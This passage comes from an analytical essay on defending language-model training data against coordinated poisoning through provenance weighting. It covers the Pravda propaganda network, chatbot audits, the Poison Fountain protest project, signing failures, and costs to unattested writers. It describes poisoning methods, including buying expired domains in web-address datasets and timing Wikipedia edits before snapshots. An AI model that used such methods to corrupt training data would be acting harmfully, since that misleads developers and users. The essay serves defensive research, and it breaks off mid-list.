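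Old web pages require more caution. A page counts as attested only if the attestation identifies who was responsible for it, not just who saved it. An organisation that crawled the web in 2009 may be able to attest that it received a page from a certain address on a certain day, but it could do the same for every anonymous page in the crawl.

The date can still be useful, because an attacker can't add pages to a 2009 collection today if the archive has protected it against changes. For a dispute that began in 2020, a developer could therefore assume that pages from 2009 are less likely to be coordinated and give them more weight. The date helps less for older disputes, because people ran propaganda campaigns long before language models existed.

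### Vouching for annotators and users

Annotators and users may have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially if they rate political or medical answers. The proposal requires a way to tell that two ratings came from different people, but it doesn't require their names.

The simplest solution is for a contractor to check its annotators' identities and give each annotator a separate random identifier for each project. The contractor signs a statement that every identifier belongs to a different person. The developer can then limit each person's influence and notice unusual patterns without learning who anyone is. The contractor still has a list linking identifiers to people, which it could lose or misuse.

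Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the 1980s, hide the connection even from the body that vouches for the person. In the RSA version, the contractor has a private key $d$ and publishes the matching values $e$ and $n$. It works as follows, leaving out some safeguards:

1. The contractor checks the annotator's identity and confirms that the person hasn't yet received a token for this task.
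2. The annotator chooses a random token $m$ and a random number $r$, and sends the contractor $m r^e \bmod n$. This hides $m$.
3. The contractor signs the hidden value without seeing the token:

$$(m r^e)^d \equiv m^d r \pmod n$$

4. The annotator divides by $r$ to get $m^d$, a valid signature on $m$.
5. The annotator submits a rating with the token and signature. The developer checks the signature and rejects any token that someone has already used.

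The contractor has never seen $m$, so it can't tell from the token which annotator submitted the rating. Each person still gets only one vote per task. An online service could do the same for users if it could check that each account belonged to a different person. Requiring a different phone number for each account is a weak check because an attacker can buy many numbers. People can also sell their tokens.

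Stronger privacy makes other defences harder. If a person's tokens can't be linked together, the developer can't measure that person's accuracy or find a group of accounts that always vote together. Giving each person a random identifier for each project is a compromise, because the developer can see such patterns for a limited time. Neither method protects someone whose description is too specific. If only one annotator is a Welsh-speaking heart surgeon, a rating labelled with those qualifications identifies that person.

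### What outsiders can verify

A developer could falsely claim to follow these steps. Publishing the corpus would let others check, but copyright, privacy and commercial interests often prevent this. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

*ZKPROV* (2025) uses such proofs to connect a model to a dataset that an authority has signed. It is intended for fields such as healthcare, where a hospital may want to know that a model used approved data but has no right to see patients' records. The system does not prove every step of training, which keeps the reported overhead under 3.3 seconds for models with up to 8 billion parameters but means that an outsider doesn't get a complete proof of how the data produced the model.

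*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how to verify the training calculations. The developer commits to a dataset, a public starting model and a training procedure, then proves that these produced the released model. The proofs for individual training steps combine into one certificate that an outsider can check in milliseconds. Creating the proofs takes far more work than checking them, and the method works only for fine-tuning that updates a small set of parameters, not for pretraining on trillions of tokens.

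The fine-tuning system can also prove that training respected quotas for different data sources. In principle, a developer could use this to show that unattested examples never exceeded an occupancy cap. But the proof would depend on the labels in the committed dataset, so a developer who had labelled all 200 flood pages as attested could still produce a valid proof.

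## What has been observed on the open web

The 200 flood pages are invented, but at least one real network publishes far more. The Pravda network is a group of Russian websites that only republish content from Telegram channels, Russian state media and official websites. CheckFirst, a Finland-based company that tracks disinformation, counted 15,046,455 articles from the network in 47 languages between June 2023 and 28 October 2026 (*Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, 2026). In the last month of that period, the sites added about 18,000 articles a day.

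VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

Under the proposal, the whole network should count as one source if one operator controls it. The number of websites is a poor guide because counts vary. CheckFirst counts 88, while NewsGuard's *Mistral Le Chat AI chatbot repeats falsehoods half the time* (2026) gives 370, including 286 that were active in April 2026.

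### What the chatbot audits measured

A chatbot can repeat a Pravda story because it learned the story in training or because it found it in a web search while answering, which is called retrieval. Weighting the training data affects only what the model learns in training. A link in an answer suggests retrieval, while an answer without a link could come from either.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts, had used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

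In April 2025, the study tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 prompts. It used four instances of each chatbot in each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. A Pravda site was cited in 34 answers (8%), almost all of them from Copilot, but only four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim.

The researchers attribute the citations of Pravda sites to data voids, subjects on which credible sources have published little. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard and produced 14 citations in 160 answers. Another five closely matched very specific Pravda stories and produced the other 20 citations, also in 160 answers. The remaining three prompts covered false claims that major media had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers cited a Pravda site.

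This suggests that 33% is far too high as an estimate of what ordinary users see. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation. The researchers reasoned that successful manipulation would produce citations across all kinds of prompts, but an attacker may well prefer subjects that nobody else covers. They also acknowledged that someone can create a data void on purpose. Because the chatbots could search the web, the audit doesn't show what the models had learned in training.

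Other tests have also found few citations. *Link by link*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, mentions a study by the institute in which popular chatbots rarely cited the network. In a test by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots cited a Pravda site for two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. But individual failures continue. In 2026, NewsGuard found that Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, repeated a false story about a typhus outbreak on a French aircraft carrier and cited a Pravda site for it.

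The proposal is also weakest in data voids, because a Pravda article keeps its full weight if no attested source has covered its subject.

### From the web into training data

There is less evidence about training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that Common Crawl contained roughly 40,000 items from the English-language Pravda site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. In a corpus of 10 billion pages, 40,000 items would make up 0.0004%.

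The 40,000 items are still 160 times the 250 documents that planted a hidden trigger in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Those experiments didn't test disputed facts, so Centrum.cz overstates their findings when it cites them as showing that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model. The 40,000 items also cover many different stories, so only a few may be about any one claim.

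A page in Common Crawl may never be used to train a model, because developers filter the archive and remove duplicates. This could remove some of the network's copied posts. Outsiders can't check what remains, because no provider in the AI Accountability Lab's review named the websites it had crawled.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model intended to treat languages more equally. Its training data excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. The developers knew of no earlier attempt to filter state propaganda out of training data in this way.

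A list of domains can only exclude sites that someone has already exposed, and the same narratives also appear elsewhere. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported a Russian propaganda narrative, partly because mainstream sites had published some of them. The best language model did better by reading the text, with an F1 score of 0.73 out of 1. F1 combines the share of propaganda pages the model found with the share of its detections that were correct. Provenance would have the same problem as the blocklist, since mainstream publishers are among those most likely to be attested.

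Links to the network also appear on trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language versions of Wikipedia, counted in a joint investigation with CheckFirst.

It is less clear whether the network's operators want to influence AI. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming", refers only to a "potential intent". Leaked documents from another Russian operation are more explicit. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) described 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions. One plan for Germany reported that the project had created 200,000 web pages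 and set a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. The plan shows the firm's aim, but not that any model learned from the articles.

The leak also shows how a developer could identify a single operator without signatures. Bloomberg confirmed that 42 of the operation's websites existed, and almost all of them used the same internet address. Looking for shared addresses won't catch every site, however. The firm planned to host an Armenian project in Turkey to hide its Russian origin.

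### People who poison data in protest

Some people poison training data to damage AI systems, not to promote a particular claim. In January 2026, the technology news site The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to direct AI crawlers to corrupted training data, mainly computer code with subtle errors. The organisers are anonymous, and some of them say they work for large AI companies.

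Earlier tools were mostly meant to deter crawlers. Nepenthes, which a pseudonymous programmer released in January 2025, traps them in an endless series of generated pages. Two months later, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced its own maze, filled with real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation.

Poison Fountain differs from a Sybil attack because one group supplies the material but many independent websites can publish it. Counting the parties that control the sites wouldn't reveal the common origin, and a participating site could validly sign the page. The proposed rule would rarely apply anyway, because a page of faulty code doesn't usually contradict an attested source. A developer could look for shared links or repeated text, although this becomes harder if the project generates new material for each visit. There is no public evidence that Poison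 Fountain has damaged a commercial model.

### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that exploit the delay between someone checking a page and a developer collecting it.

The first attack targets datasets that consist of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of image links and captions, and each developer downloads the images later. When a domain on such a list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60.

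The second attack targets Wikipedia. Volunteers often remove malicious edits quickly, but many developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot process copied articles at predictable times, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. The snapshot would keep the false text even if a volunteer removed it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could affect 6.5% of Wikipedia articles if there were no other defences.

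A hash for each image would reveal the first attack, but it would also reject images that a website had only resized. A publisher registry based on domain names would need to check for changes of ownership, or the buyer of an expired domain could inherit the previous owner's attestation. Hashes and signatures don't stop the second attack, because a signed snapshot would preserve the malicious edit. Carlini and colleagues suggested taking snapshots of articles in random order or holding back recent edits until volunteers have had time to review them.

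Expired domains can also undermine how certificates are issued. In 2024, the security company watchTowr paid $20 for an expired domain that had once hosted the ownership records for .mobi websites and that many systems still consulted. The researchers showed they could have used false ownership details to get a certificate authority to issue a certificate for someone else's website. Certificate authorities have since had to phase out this way of checking ownership.

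Copying Wikipedia is another way to avoid its volunteer editors. Baker and Bengani reported that the Social Design Agency proposed an Armenian clone with pro-Russian narratives in its most-read pages. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia that appeared in January 2026, and their internet provider suspended them in June. The clones would not have Wikipedia's provenance unless a pipeline merged them with the original as near duplicates.

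### How much content is signed

*Metawatch* (2026) measures how many news images carry C2PA manifests. It is a project of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. On 1 November 2026, about 40 of the 7,350 images sampled (0.54%) had a manifest, up from 15 of 6,845 (0.22%) in July.

The survey runs once a month on a selected list of major news publishers. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), the survey checks the lead image in up to 20 recent articles from each site. The November survey reached 477 of the 554 sites on its list. The sample isn't random, and some sites may serve different images to crawlers than to readers. When a manifest is missing, it's also hard to determine from the survey whether the publisher never added one or a delivery service removed it.

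IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 manifests for July were valid, covering only 0.19% of the sample. Of the other two, one was invalid because the image had changed after signing and the other because its certificate had expired.

Even the valid manifests would have been of little use for the proposal, because none of the 15 certificates belonged to a newspaper or broadcaster. Six belonged to OpenAI, four to the IPTC, three to Adobe and two to Canva. OpenAI adds manifests to images that its models generate, and the IPTC's four were on its own website. A manifest can name the publisher in a separate signed statement, but Metawatch doesn't yet examine those statements.

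IPTC (2026) recommends that publishers use such statements, because the main signature identifies only the signing tool. The publisher signs this second statement with its own certificate, which a verifier can check against the IPTC's Verified News Publishers List. The list launched with certificates for the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR (IPTC, 2024). France Télévisions has since joined and signs videos of its daily news broadcasts, bringing the total to at least four publishers.

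There doesn't seem to be a comparable survey of text. C2PA's plain-text method is still new, and signed text is probably rarer than signed images. Some cameras, editing programs and image generators add manifests automatically, but publishers usually have to change their own systems to sign articles.

### What a discount does when almost nothing is attested

Suppose 0.54% of web pages are attested, the same share as in the image survey, and the attested pages are spread evenly across subjects. If 20 pages discuss a fact, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them is attested. The chance that at least two are, the minimum for verified disagreement, is about 0.5%.

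The proposal would therefore have no effect in about nine out of ten such cases. In most of the others, only one page would be attested, and under a strict cap it could outweigh many unattested pages even if it was wrong. Attested sources would cluster around major news events, so there would be more of them for a national election than for a village's history.

A developer could instead give less weight to every unattested page without checking for contradictions. The following table shows how this would change the balance of the training data.

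| Weight of each unattested page | Attested share of total training weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54% |
| 0.1 | 5.1% |
| 0.01 | 35% |
| 0 | 100% |

If unattested pages had a weight of 0.01, the attested pages, about one in 185, would provide more than a third of the total training weight. But the discount would not help resolve conflicts between unattested pages, because a Pravda article would still have as much influence as an unsigned report from a careful local newspaper.

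For now, a developer would have to rely mainly on institutional attestation, such as publisher registries and statements from archives. These can cover websites that don't sign anything, but someone has to create and maintain them.

### When attestation fails

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025. The following month, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a new shot with an unsigned image from another camera and then sign the result. The same method could give an AI-generated image a genuine signature.

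The failure was in the camera's software, which signed an image without a reliable record of where all of it came from. Nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. Nikon suspended the service within days and then announced that it would revoke all the certificates it had issued. Nobody is known to have used the flaw to deceive the public before then, so the response seems to have come in time, but the revocation also covered certificates used to sign genuine photographs.

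An attacker can also take over a publisher's account. In May 2024, the Polish Press Agency's news service carried a false report that Poland would mobilise 200,000 men. The agency withdrew it within minutes, then had to withdraw it again when it reappeared. Because the report came through the agency's own publishing system, automatic signing would have given it a valid signature. Revoking the agency's certificate would also affect genuine reports, so a training pipeline would need to check for retractions instead.

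A prompt denial doesn't always stop a false report. In May 2017, hackers posted fake remarks attributed to Qatar's ruler on the website of the country's state news agency. Qatar denied them, but media elsewhere in the Gulf kept reporting them. Less than two weeks later, during a wider dispute, four Arab states cut ties with Qatar.

Malicious software provides more examples of valid signatures that misled people.

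| Case | What failed | When revocation came |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges | Attackers used signing keys that belonged to two hardware companies | July 2010, about a month after researchers publicly identified it |
| SolarWinds Orion, a network management program | Attackers changed the program before the company signed it | March 2021, about a year after the altered updates first went out |
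| Fake Microsoft Teams installers | Criminals obtained signatures through legitimate signing services | October 2025, after weeks of use |

In each case, revocation came after attackers had used the signatures. Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers had installed an altered update before anyone discovered the attack.

The fake installers are the closest parallel to an attacker with 200 certificates. Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates to stop that campaign, and said the criminals had used its own signing service and those of DigiCert, GlobalSign and SSL.com. The IPTC endorses the same three outside companies, and Trufo, to issue certificates to verified publishers. The IPTC also approves each publisher itself, and the proposal would depend heavily on how well it does this.

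Revoking a certificate late may cause less harm with training data than with software. A malicious program can act as soon as someone installs it, but a false document affects a model only when a developer trains on it. If the developer checks certificates again just before training, a month's delay may not matter, but a year's delay is more dangerous because the developer may already have trained and released a model.

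Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, found that authorities sometimes set the revocation date too late, so systems could keep accepting malware that attackers had signed before that date.

IPTC's (2024) credential policy for news publishers normally allows up to 30 days to fix a problem before revocation, with less time or none in some safety-critical cases. Someone publishing at the Pravda network's recent rate could sign about 540,000 articles with a stolen key in 30 days. IPTC (2026) reports that it updated the rules for verifying publishers at its autumn meeting that year.

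### State media that can sign correctly

A state outlet can publish propaganda under its own name with a valid signature. The Pravda network's most republished sources include the Russian state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti. Both have identifiable owners, so a developer could treat their articles as attested.

The IPTC's list wouldn't necessarily exclude them for inaccurate reporting. The IPTC verifies that an organisation publishes journalistic news but doesn't judge the quality or truth of that news. Its 2024 policy lists false registration details, misuse of credentials and requests from the publisher as examples of grounds for revocation. The IPTC can still reject an application, and a developer can leave an outlet off its own list.

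Identifying state media makes their copies easier to limit. Suppose two independent news agencies report A and TASS reports B. A model trained on these three sources gives B a probability of 33%. With an occupancy cap of one tenth, even 15 million copies from the Pravda network could raise this to only 39%. But if the developer counts RIA Novosti as another independent source for B, the probability starts at 50% and the copies could raise it to 55%, making B more probable than A. The Russian state owns both TASS and RIA Novosti, so they should count as one source.

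It is harder to judge whether sources are independent when publishers have different owners but face the same censorship. *TildeOpen LLM* notes that most Russian-language web content is produced under Russian law. Two private publishers there might give the same account because contradicting it would be illegal.

A more difficult problem is that the proposal deliberately preserves disagreement between attested sources. Baker and Bengani reported that Ruwiki, an openly Russian alternative to Wikipedia, describes the 2022 massacre in the Ukrainian city of Bucha as a "provocation". If a developer treated Ruwiki as attested, the model would learn Ruwiki's account as one side of a dispute. Some chatbots already present propaganda this way. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that chatbots treated Pravda sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports" in about a third of the answers that cited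 them.

A developer who wants to avoid this has to judge the source's reliability as well as its identity. The TildeOpen team used EU sanctions for part of that judgement, but other governments would produce different lists. Excluding all publicly funded media would be too broad because it would remove the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and WDR, the three organisations the IPTC named when it launched its list.

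## What is lost when unattested sources are discounted

A developer who discounts unattested pages will sometimes discount true ones. In the agent-memory tests, accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.042 when the true evidence came through an untrusted channel. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent loss in training, so the nearest evidence comes from audits of existing filters and old disputes whose outcome is now known.

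### Whose writing the filters keep

OpenAI selected web text for GPT-3, its 2020 model, with a filter that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and popular online articles. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. For 968 of the schools, they compared the average score of the articles with data on the school and its area.

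Larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county, and doubling local home values added 1 point. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Gururangan and colleagues also used the filter to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high ratings for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings, and found no significant difference. Among students' opinion pieces, those written in the first or second person scored 5 points lower, which suggests that the filter may also give eyewitness accounts lower scores.

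More recent audits have looked at other groups. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open training corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly higher share of those mentioning cisgender people.

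Two student annotators then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure isn't an estimate for the whole web, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

Provenance weighting wouldn't repeat these errors, since it ignores style and vocabulary. But a rural school newspaper is unlikely to have a signing certificate or be listed in a publisher registry. If attestation takes money and technical staff, the weighting could still disadvantage many of the same writers.

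### Publishers that withdraw from training

The rule also depends on attested sources remaining in the training data. Many news publishers now use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers not to collect their pages.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a Data Provenance Initiative study, examined 14,000 web domains behind three open training corpora. Among the largest domains, the share of news text on sites that fully barred at least one tracked crawler rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year. Restrictive files were much more common on the 2,000 domains with the most text (26.5%) than in a random sample (3.4%).

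Less reliable news sites have mostly stayed open to AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,179 reputable news sites with 493 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. In May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler. If a developer dropped every site that barred one, the share of misinformation sites in this sample would rise from 13% to 26%.

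At least one developer has a similar policy. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers removed a site's pages from all their older crawls if the site had since blocked any of a list of AI crawlers. English lost the most text, and most of the other losses were in European languages with plenty of online text.

Robots.txt is only a request, however, and some sites block crawlers outright. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group blocked them. The groups may therefore differ less in what crawlers can collect than in what their robots.txt files allow.

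Withdrawal also varies by country and by size. In *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots*, Tobitt (2026) reported that 79% of almost 100 leading UK and US news sites blocked at least one training crawler. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* covers about 500 publishers worldwide, half of which blocked none. Ordinary websites rarely opt out. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites in five central European countries and found opt-out rates ranging from 0.7% for German sites to 3.8% for Czech ones.

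The publishers best able to sign their work may also be the ones withdrawing it from AI crawlers. The IPTC's list of verified news publishers has grown to at least eight, with Deutsche Welle, AFP, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ among the newer members. The BBC, one of the first on the list, said in October 2023 that it had blocked the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl. But the BBC is only one case, and the list consists of broadcasters and news agencies, while Fletcher (2024), in *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, found that the websites of established newspapers were more likely to block crawlers than those of broadcasters. An overlap is plausible, since both signing and blocking are easier for organisations with technical staff, but nobody appears to have checked how many publishers on the list block crawlers.

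To see the effect of such an overlap in the flood example, suppose each of the five attested sources has a 60% chance of withdrawing, independently of the others. At least one attested source remains on each side in only 50% of cases. In another 42%, attested sources remain on only one side, so the training data contains no disagreement between them. In the last 8%, all five withdraw and the 200 unattested pages keep their full weight.

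Some publishers withhold their content only from developers that don't pay. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) lists the Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde among newspapers that allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, and attributes such exceptions to licensing agreements. A wealthy developer could therefore keep attested sources that an open project would lose.

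Older text may disappear too. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC, had opted out of Common Crawl, and that an industry group had asked the archive to honour requests to remove stored content.

Some of the lost text has few substitutes. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, removed questions whose reference pages belonged to publishers that had opted out of AI use, which cut the set from 2,664 questions to 1,855. The paper notes that the answers to such niche questions may appear on very few websites.

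### When the critics were right about airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on Twitter that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It said the virus spread mainly through contact and through droplets that fall quickly. Some scientists thought people were also inhaling much smaller particles, called aerosols, which can stay in the air and build up indoors. The WHO accepted this in stages over the next 13 months.

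The table below estimates what a model would have learned if a developer had retrained it at each date. It assumes that 200 unattested pages said the virus was airborne, that an occupancy cap of one tenth of the attested weight applied, and that the WHO and the agencies following it counted as one source. The last two columns give the model's probability that the virus was airborne, using a narrow and a broad list of attested sources respectively.

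| Date | What changed | National and international health agencies only | Agencies, journals and newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The WHO says the virus isn't airborne | 9% | 9% |
| 29 March | The Los Angeles Times reports an outbreak in a choir, which county officials attribute to spread through the air | 9% | 55% |
| April | Lidia Morawska and Junji Cao argue for airborne spread in *Environment International* | 9% | 70% |
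| May and June | No new position from these sources | 9% | 70% |
| July | 239 scientists support an appeal in *Clinical Infectious Diseases*, and the WHO says that short-range aerosol spread can't be ruled out | 9% | 70% |
| August and September | No lasting change | 9% | 70% |
| October | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accepts that airborne spread sometimes occurs | 55% | 77% |
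| November 2020 to March 2021 | No change in the WHO's position | 55% | 77% |
| 30 April 2021 | The WHO accepts that aerosols can infect people beyond close range | 100% if this replaces its 2020 statement | 100% if this replaces its 2020 statement |

The July appeal adds nothing to the count because Morawska also co-wrote it. A developer might reasonably count some of its 239 supporters separately.

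The critics would have had attested support after one day with the broad list, but only after six months with the narrow one. The choice of agencies also matters, because China's health commission had said in February that aerosol spread was possible in enclosed spaces. If the developer had counted that as contradicting the WHO, the narrow list would have given 55% from the start.

The count of independent sources matters just as much. If ten agencies that all followed the WHO had each counted as a separate source, the April figure with the broad list would have been 24% instead of 70%.

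The literal wording of the rule also causes a problem. On 28 March, an unattested page that repeated the WHO's statement contradicted no attested source in the table, so it would have kept its full weight. With 200 such pages at full weight and a cap only on the unattested pages that dissented, the probability of airborne spread would have been about 0.05%. The cap therefore has to cover unattested pages on both sides.

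We are judging this case in hindsight. That same spring, many unattested pages claimed that 5G phone masts caused COVID-19, and the cap would have limited that claim too. The rule would have treated the two claims alike until attested sources took up one of them.

### A document whose source had to stay anonymous

On 8 March 1971, activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than 1,000 files. They mailed copies to journalists and politicians under the name "Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI". Two members of Congress gave their copies to the FBI. The Washington Post checked that its copies were genuine and published a story on 24 March, although the Attorney General had asked it not to.

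Files that anonymous burglars stole from the FBI showed that it was spying on political groups, and one file contained the unexplained word COINTELPRO. Later document requests and a Senate investigation confirmed that this was a secret programme to disrupt such groups. The burglars would have gone to prison if they had signed their names, and the first of them came forward only in 2014.

Under the proposal, the files would have been unattested for 16 days. The Post's confirmation would then have counted as institutional attestation, because an accountable body had vouched for the record without identifying the people who supplied it. The rule can accept an anonymous source, but only if some institution is willing to check the material. If the Post had also returned its copies and the FBI had denied that they were real, the FBI's denial would have been the only attested account. With a cap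 of one tenth, the true account would have had a probability of at most 9%.

### The objection from testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice causes a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. One of her main examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves a Black defendant despite strong evidence that he is innocent. The jury wrongs the defendant by failing to respect him as someone who knows what happened, and it also wrongs everyone who needed the truth.

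Weighting by provenance doesn't fit this definition exactly, because Fricker excludes innocent mistakes and a program that checks for a signature has no view about the writer. Elizabeth Anderson's account in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012) fits better. She argued that institutions can treat speakers unjustly without anyone being prejudiced, if they judge credibility by markers that some groups have had less chance to acquire, such as a good education.

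A certificate would be a marker of this kind. A national broadcaster can easily get one, but a village newspaper may never have heard of certificates, and a refugee or sex worker may be in danger if anyone records their identity. Anderson's objection is about who can pass the test, so applying the same test to everyone doesn't answer it.

The objection is weaker where attestation does indicate accuracy or independence. Counting 200 fake pages by one person as a single source does that person no wrong. But the developer can't tell those pages from pages written by 200 honest residents, so stopping the attack also harms the residents by discounting what they wrote.

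### Ways to reduce the cost

The proposal limits the harm by discounting pages only where they contradict an attested source. This protects most of what a village newspaper prints, including its account of local customs that no attested source has described. It does not protect the most valuable claims of whistleblowers or the early critics of the WHO, because those claims contradicted an official body.

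A cap discounts those critics less than exclusion does. In March 2020, a cap would have kept the model's probability for airborne spread at 9% instead of zero, and a user who asked about dissenting views might have heard of it. But a chatbot that usually gives its most probable answer would still have told most people that the virus wasn't airborne. Adding a floor, a minimum total weight for unattested pages, would help more. A floor equal to the weight of one ordinary source, combined with the cap, would have raised the probability to 52%, but an attacker with a false claim would get the same benefit.

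A developer could also give a source more weight when independent evidence confirms its claims. Suppose the developer starts with even odds on whether a source has an accuracy of 0.8 or 0.55. Each claim that proves correct multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by about 1.45, so the source needs seven correct claims in a row to reach 10 to 1. A resident who writes about one flood will never have that record. An attacker could build it by copying seven well-known facts, so the developer could count only claims that were in dispute at the time and that a trusted timestamp or archive can date. But then even fewer small sources would have enough claims to qualify.

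One document's standing is often easier to raise than its sender's. When a newspaper authenticates a leaked file, the pipeline can mark that file as attested without trusting everything else from the same sender. The change reaches users only after the developer retrains the model.

Making certificates free would leave other obstacles to signing. According to Kaptur's trade article *Content provenance grows up* (2026), only hardware and software that have passed C2PA's conformance programme can now produce trusted signatures. The IPTC plans to support a simple reference tool so that publishers don't each have to build one.

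Small publishers may also never turn signing on. In Lawenda's study of AI opt-outs, settings that a platform switched on by default reached 60% to 95% of its sites, while settings that owners had to switch on themselves reached at most 2.1%. If signing follows the same pattern, few small publishers' pages will be signed unless website platforms sign them automatically.

Automatic signatures must also identify the right party. In IPTC's July survey of news images, outlets in Kyrgyzstan, Chad and Mauritania were among the few with signed images, but the certificates named software companies rather than the outlets.

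Pseudonymous signing lets a writer use the same key repeatedly without giving a name. The burglars in Pennsylvania could have used such a key to show that all their packages came from the same group, though not that the files were genuine. But a Sybil attacker can create 200 keys as easily as one. To prevent this, an accountable body would have to check each person once and issue them a single blind-signed token for each subject. Journalists' unions or universities might do this for people who trust them, but someone leaking secret files may not want to approach one.

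Finally, the developer could apply the discount to disputed facts and leave disputed values alone. When sources disagree about how many people a flood killed, it makes sense to ask which are independent and accurate, because there is a true answer. There is no such answer to whether the government should have moved the village, and discounting unattested opinions on that question would only make institutions' opinions more prominent. Stranisci and colleagues' annotators saw a similar danger in filtering and wanted to keep 54 sentences because removing them would lose a political viewpoint.

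The airborne dispute shows how hard the separation can be. Part of it concerned how people were catching the virus, a question of fact. Another part concerned the word "airborne", which many infection-control specialists reserved for diseases such as measles that spread easily over long distances. Scientists also disagreed about how much evidence health agencies needed before recommending better ventilation, which depends on how they weigh the harm of acting too early against that of acting too late. All three points could appear in one paragraph of a single page, so a program that discounted whole pages would suppress the judgement about precautions along with the claim about the virus. Discounting individual sentences would avoid some of this, if the program could identify which sentences state facts.

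## Government guidance, law and the case for calling it a requirement

Security agencies and standards bodies already tell developers to record where training data came from. They give much less guidance on what to do when sources disagree, and one piece of official advice would favour the 200 flood pages.

### What the security agencies advise

*AI Data Security* (2025) is a guidance sheet by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

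The agencies recommend using authoritative sources as far as possible and logging the path that data takes through a system. The log should be a signed, append-only database, so that nobody can secretly change an earlier entry. The original data should carry a digital signature, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. This advice covers fine-tuning examples and preference labels as well as pretraining data.

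These measures protect data that someone has already collected. For data from the web, NSA (2025) distinguishes three cases:

- **Lists of web addresses**, such as LAION. The curator should publish a hash of each item, and developers should discard any download that doesn't match.
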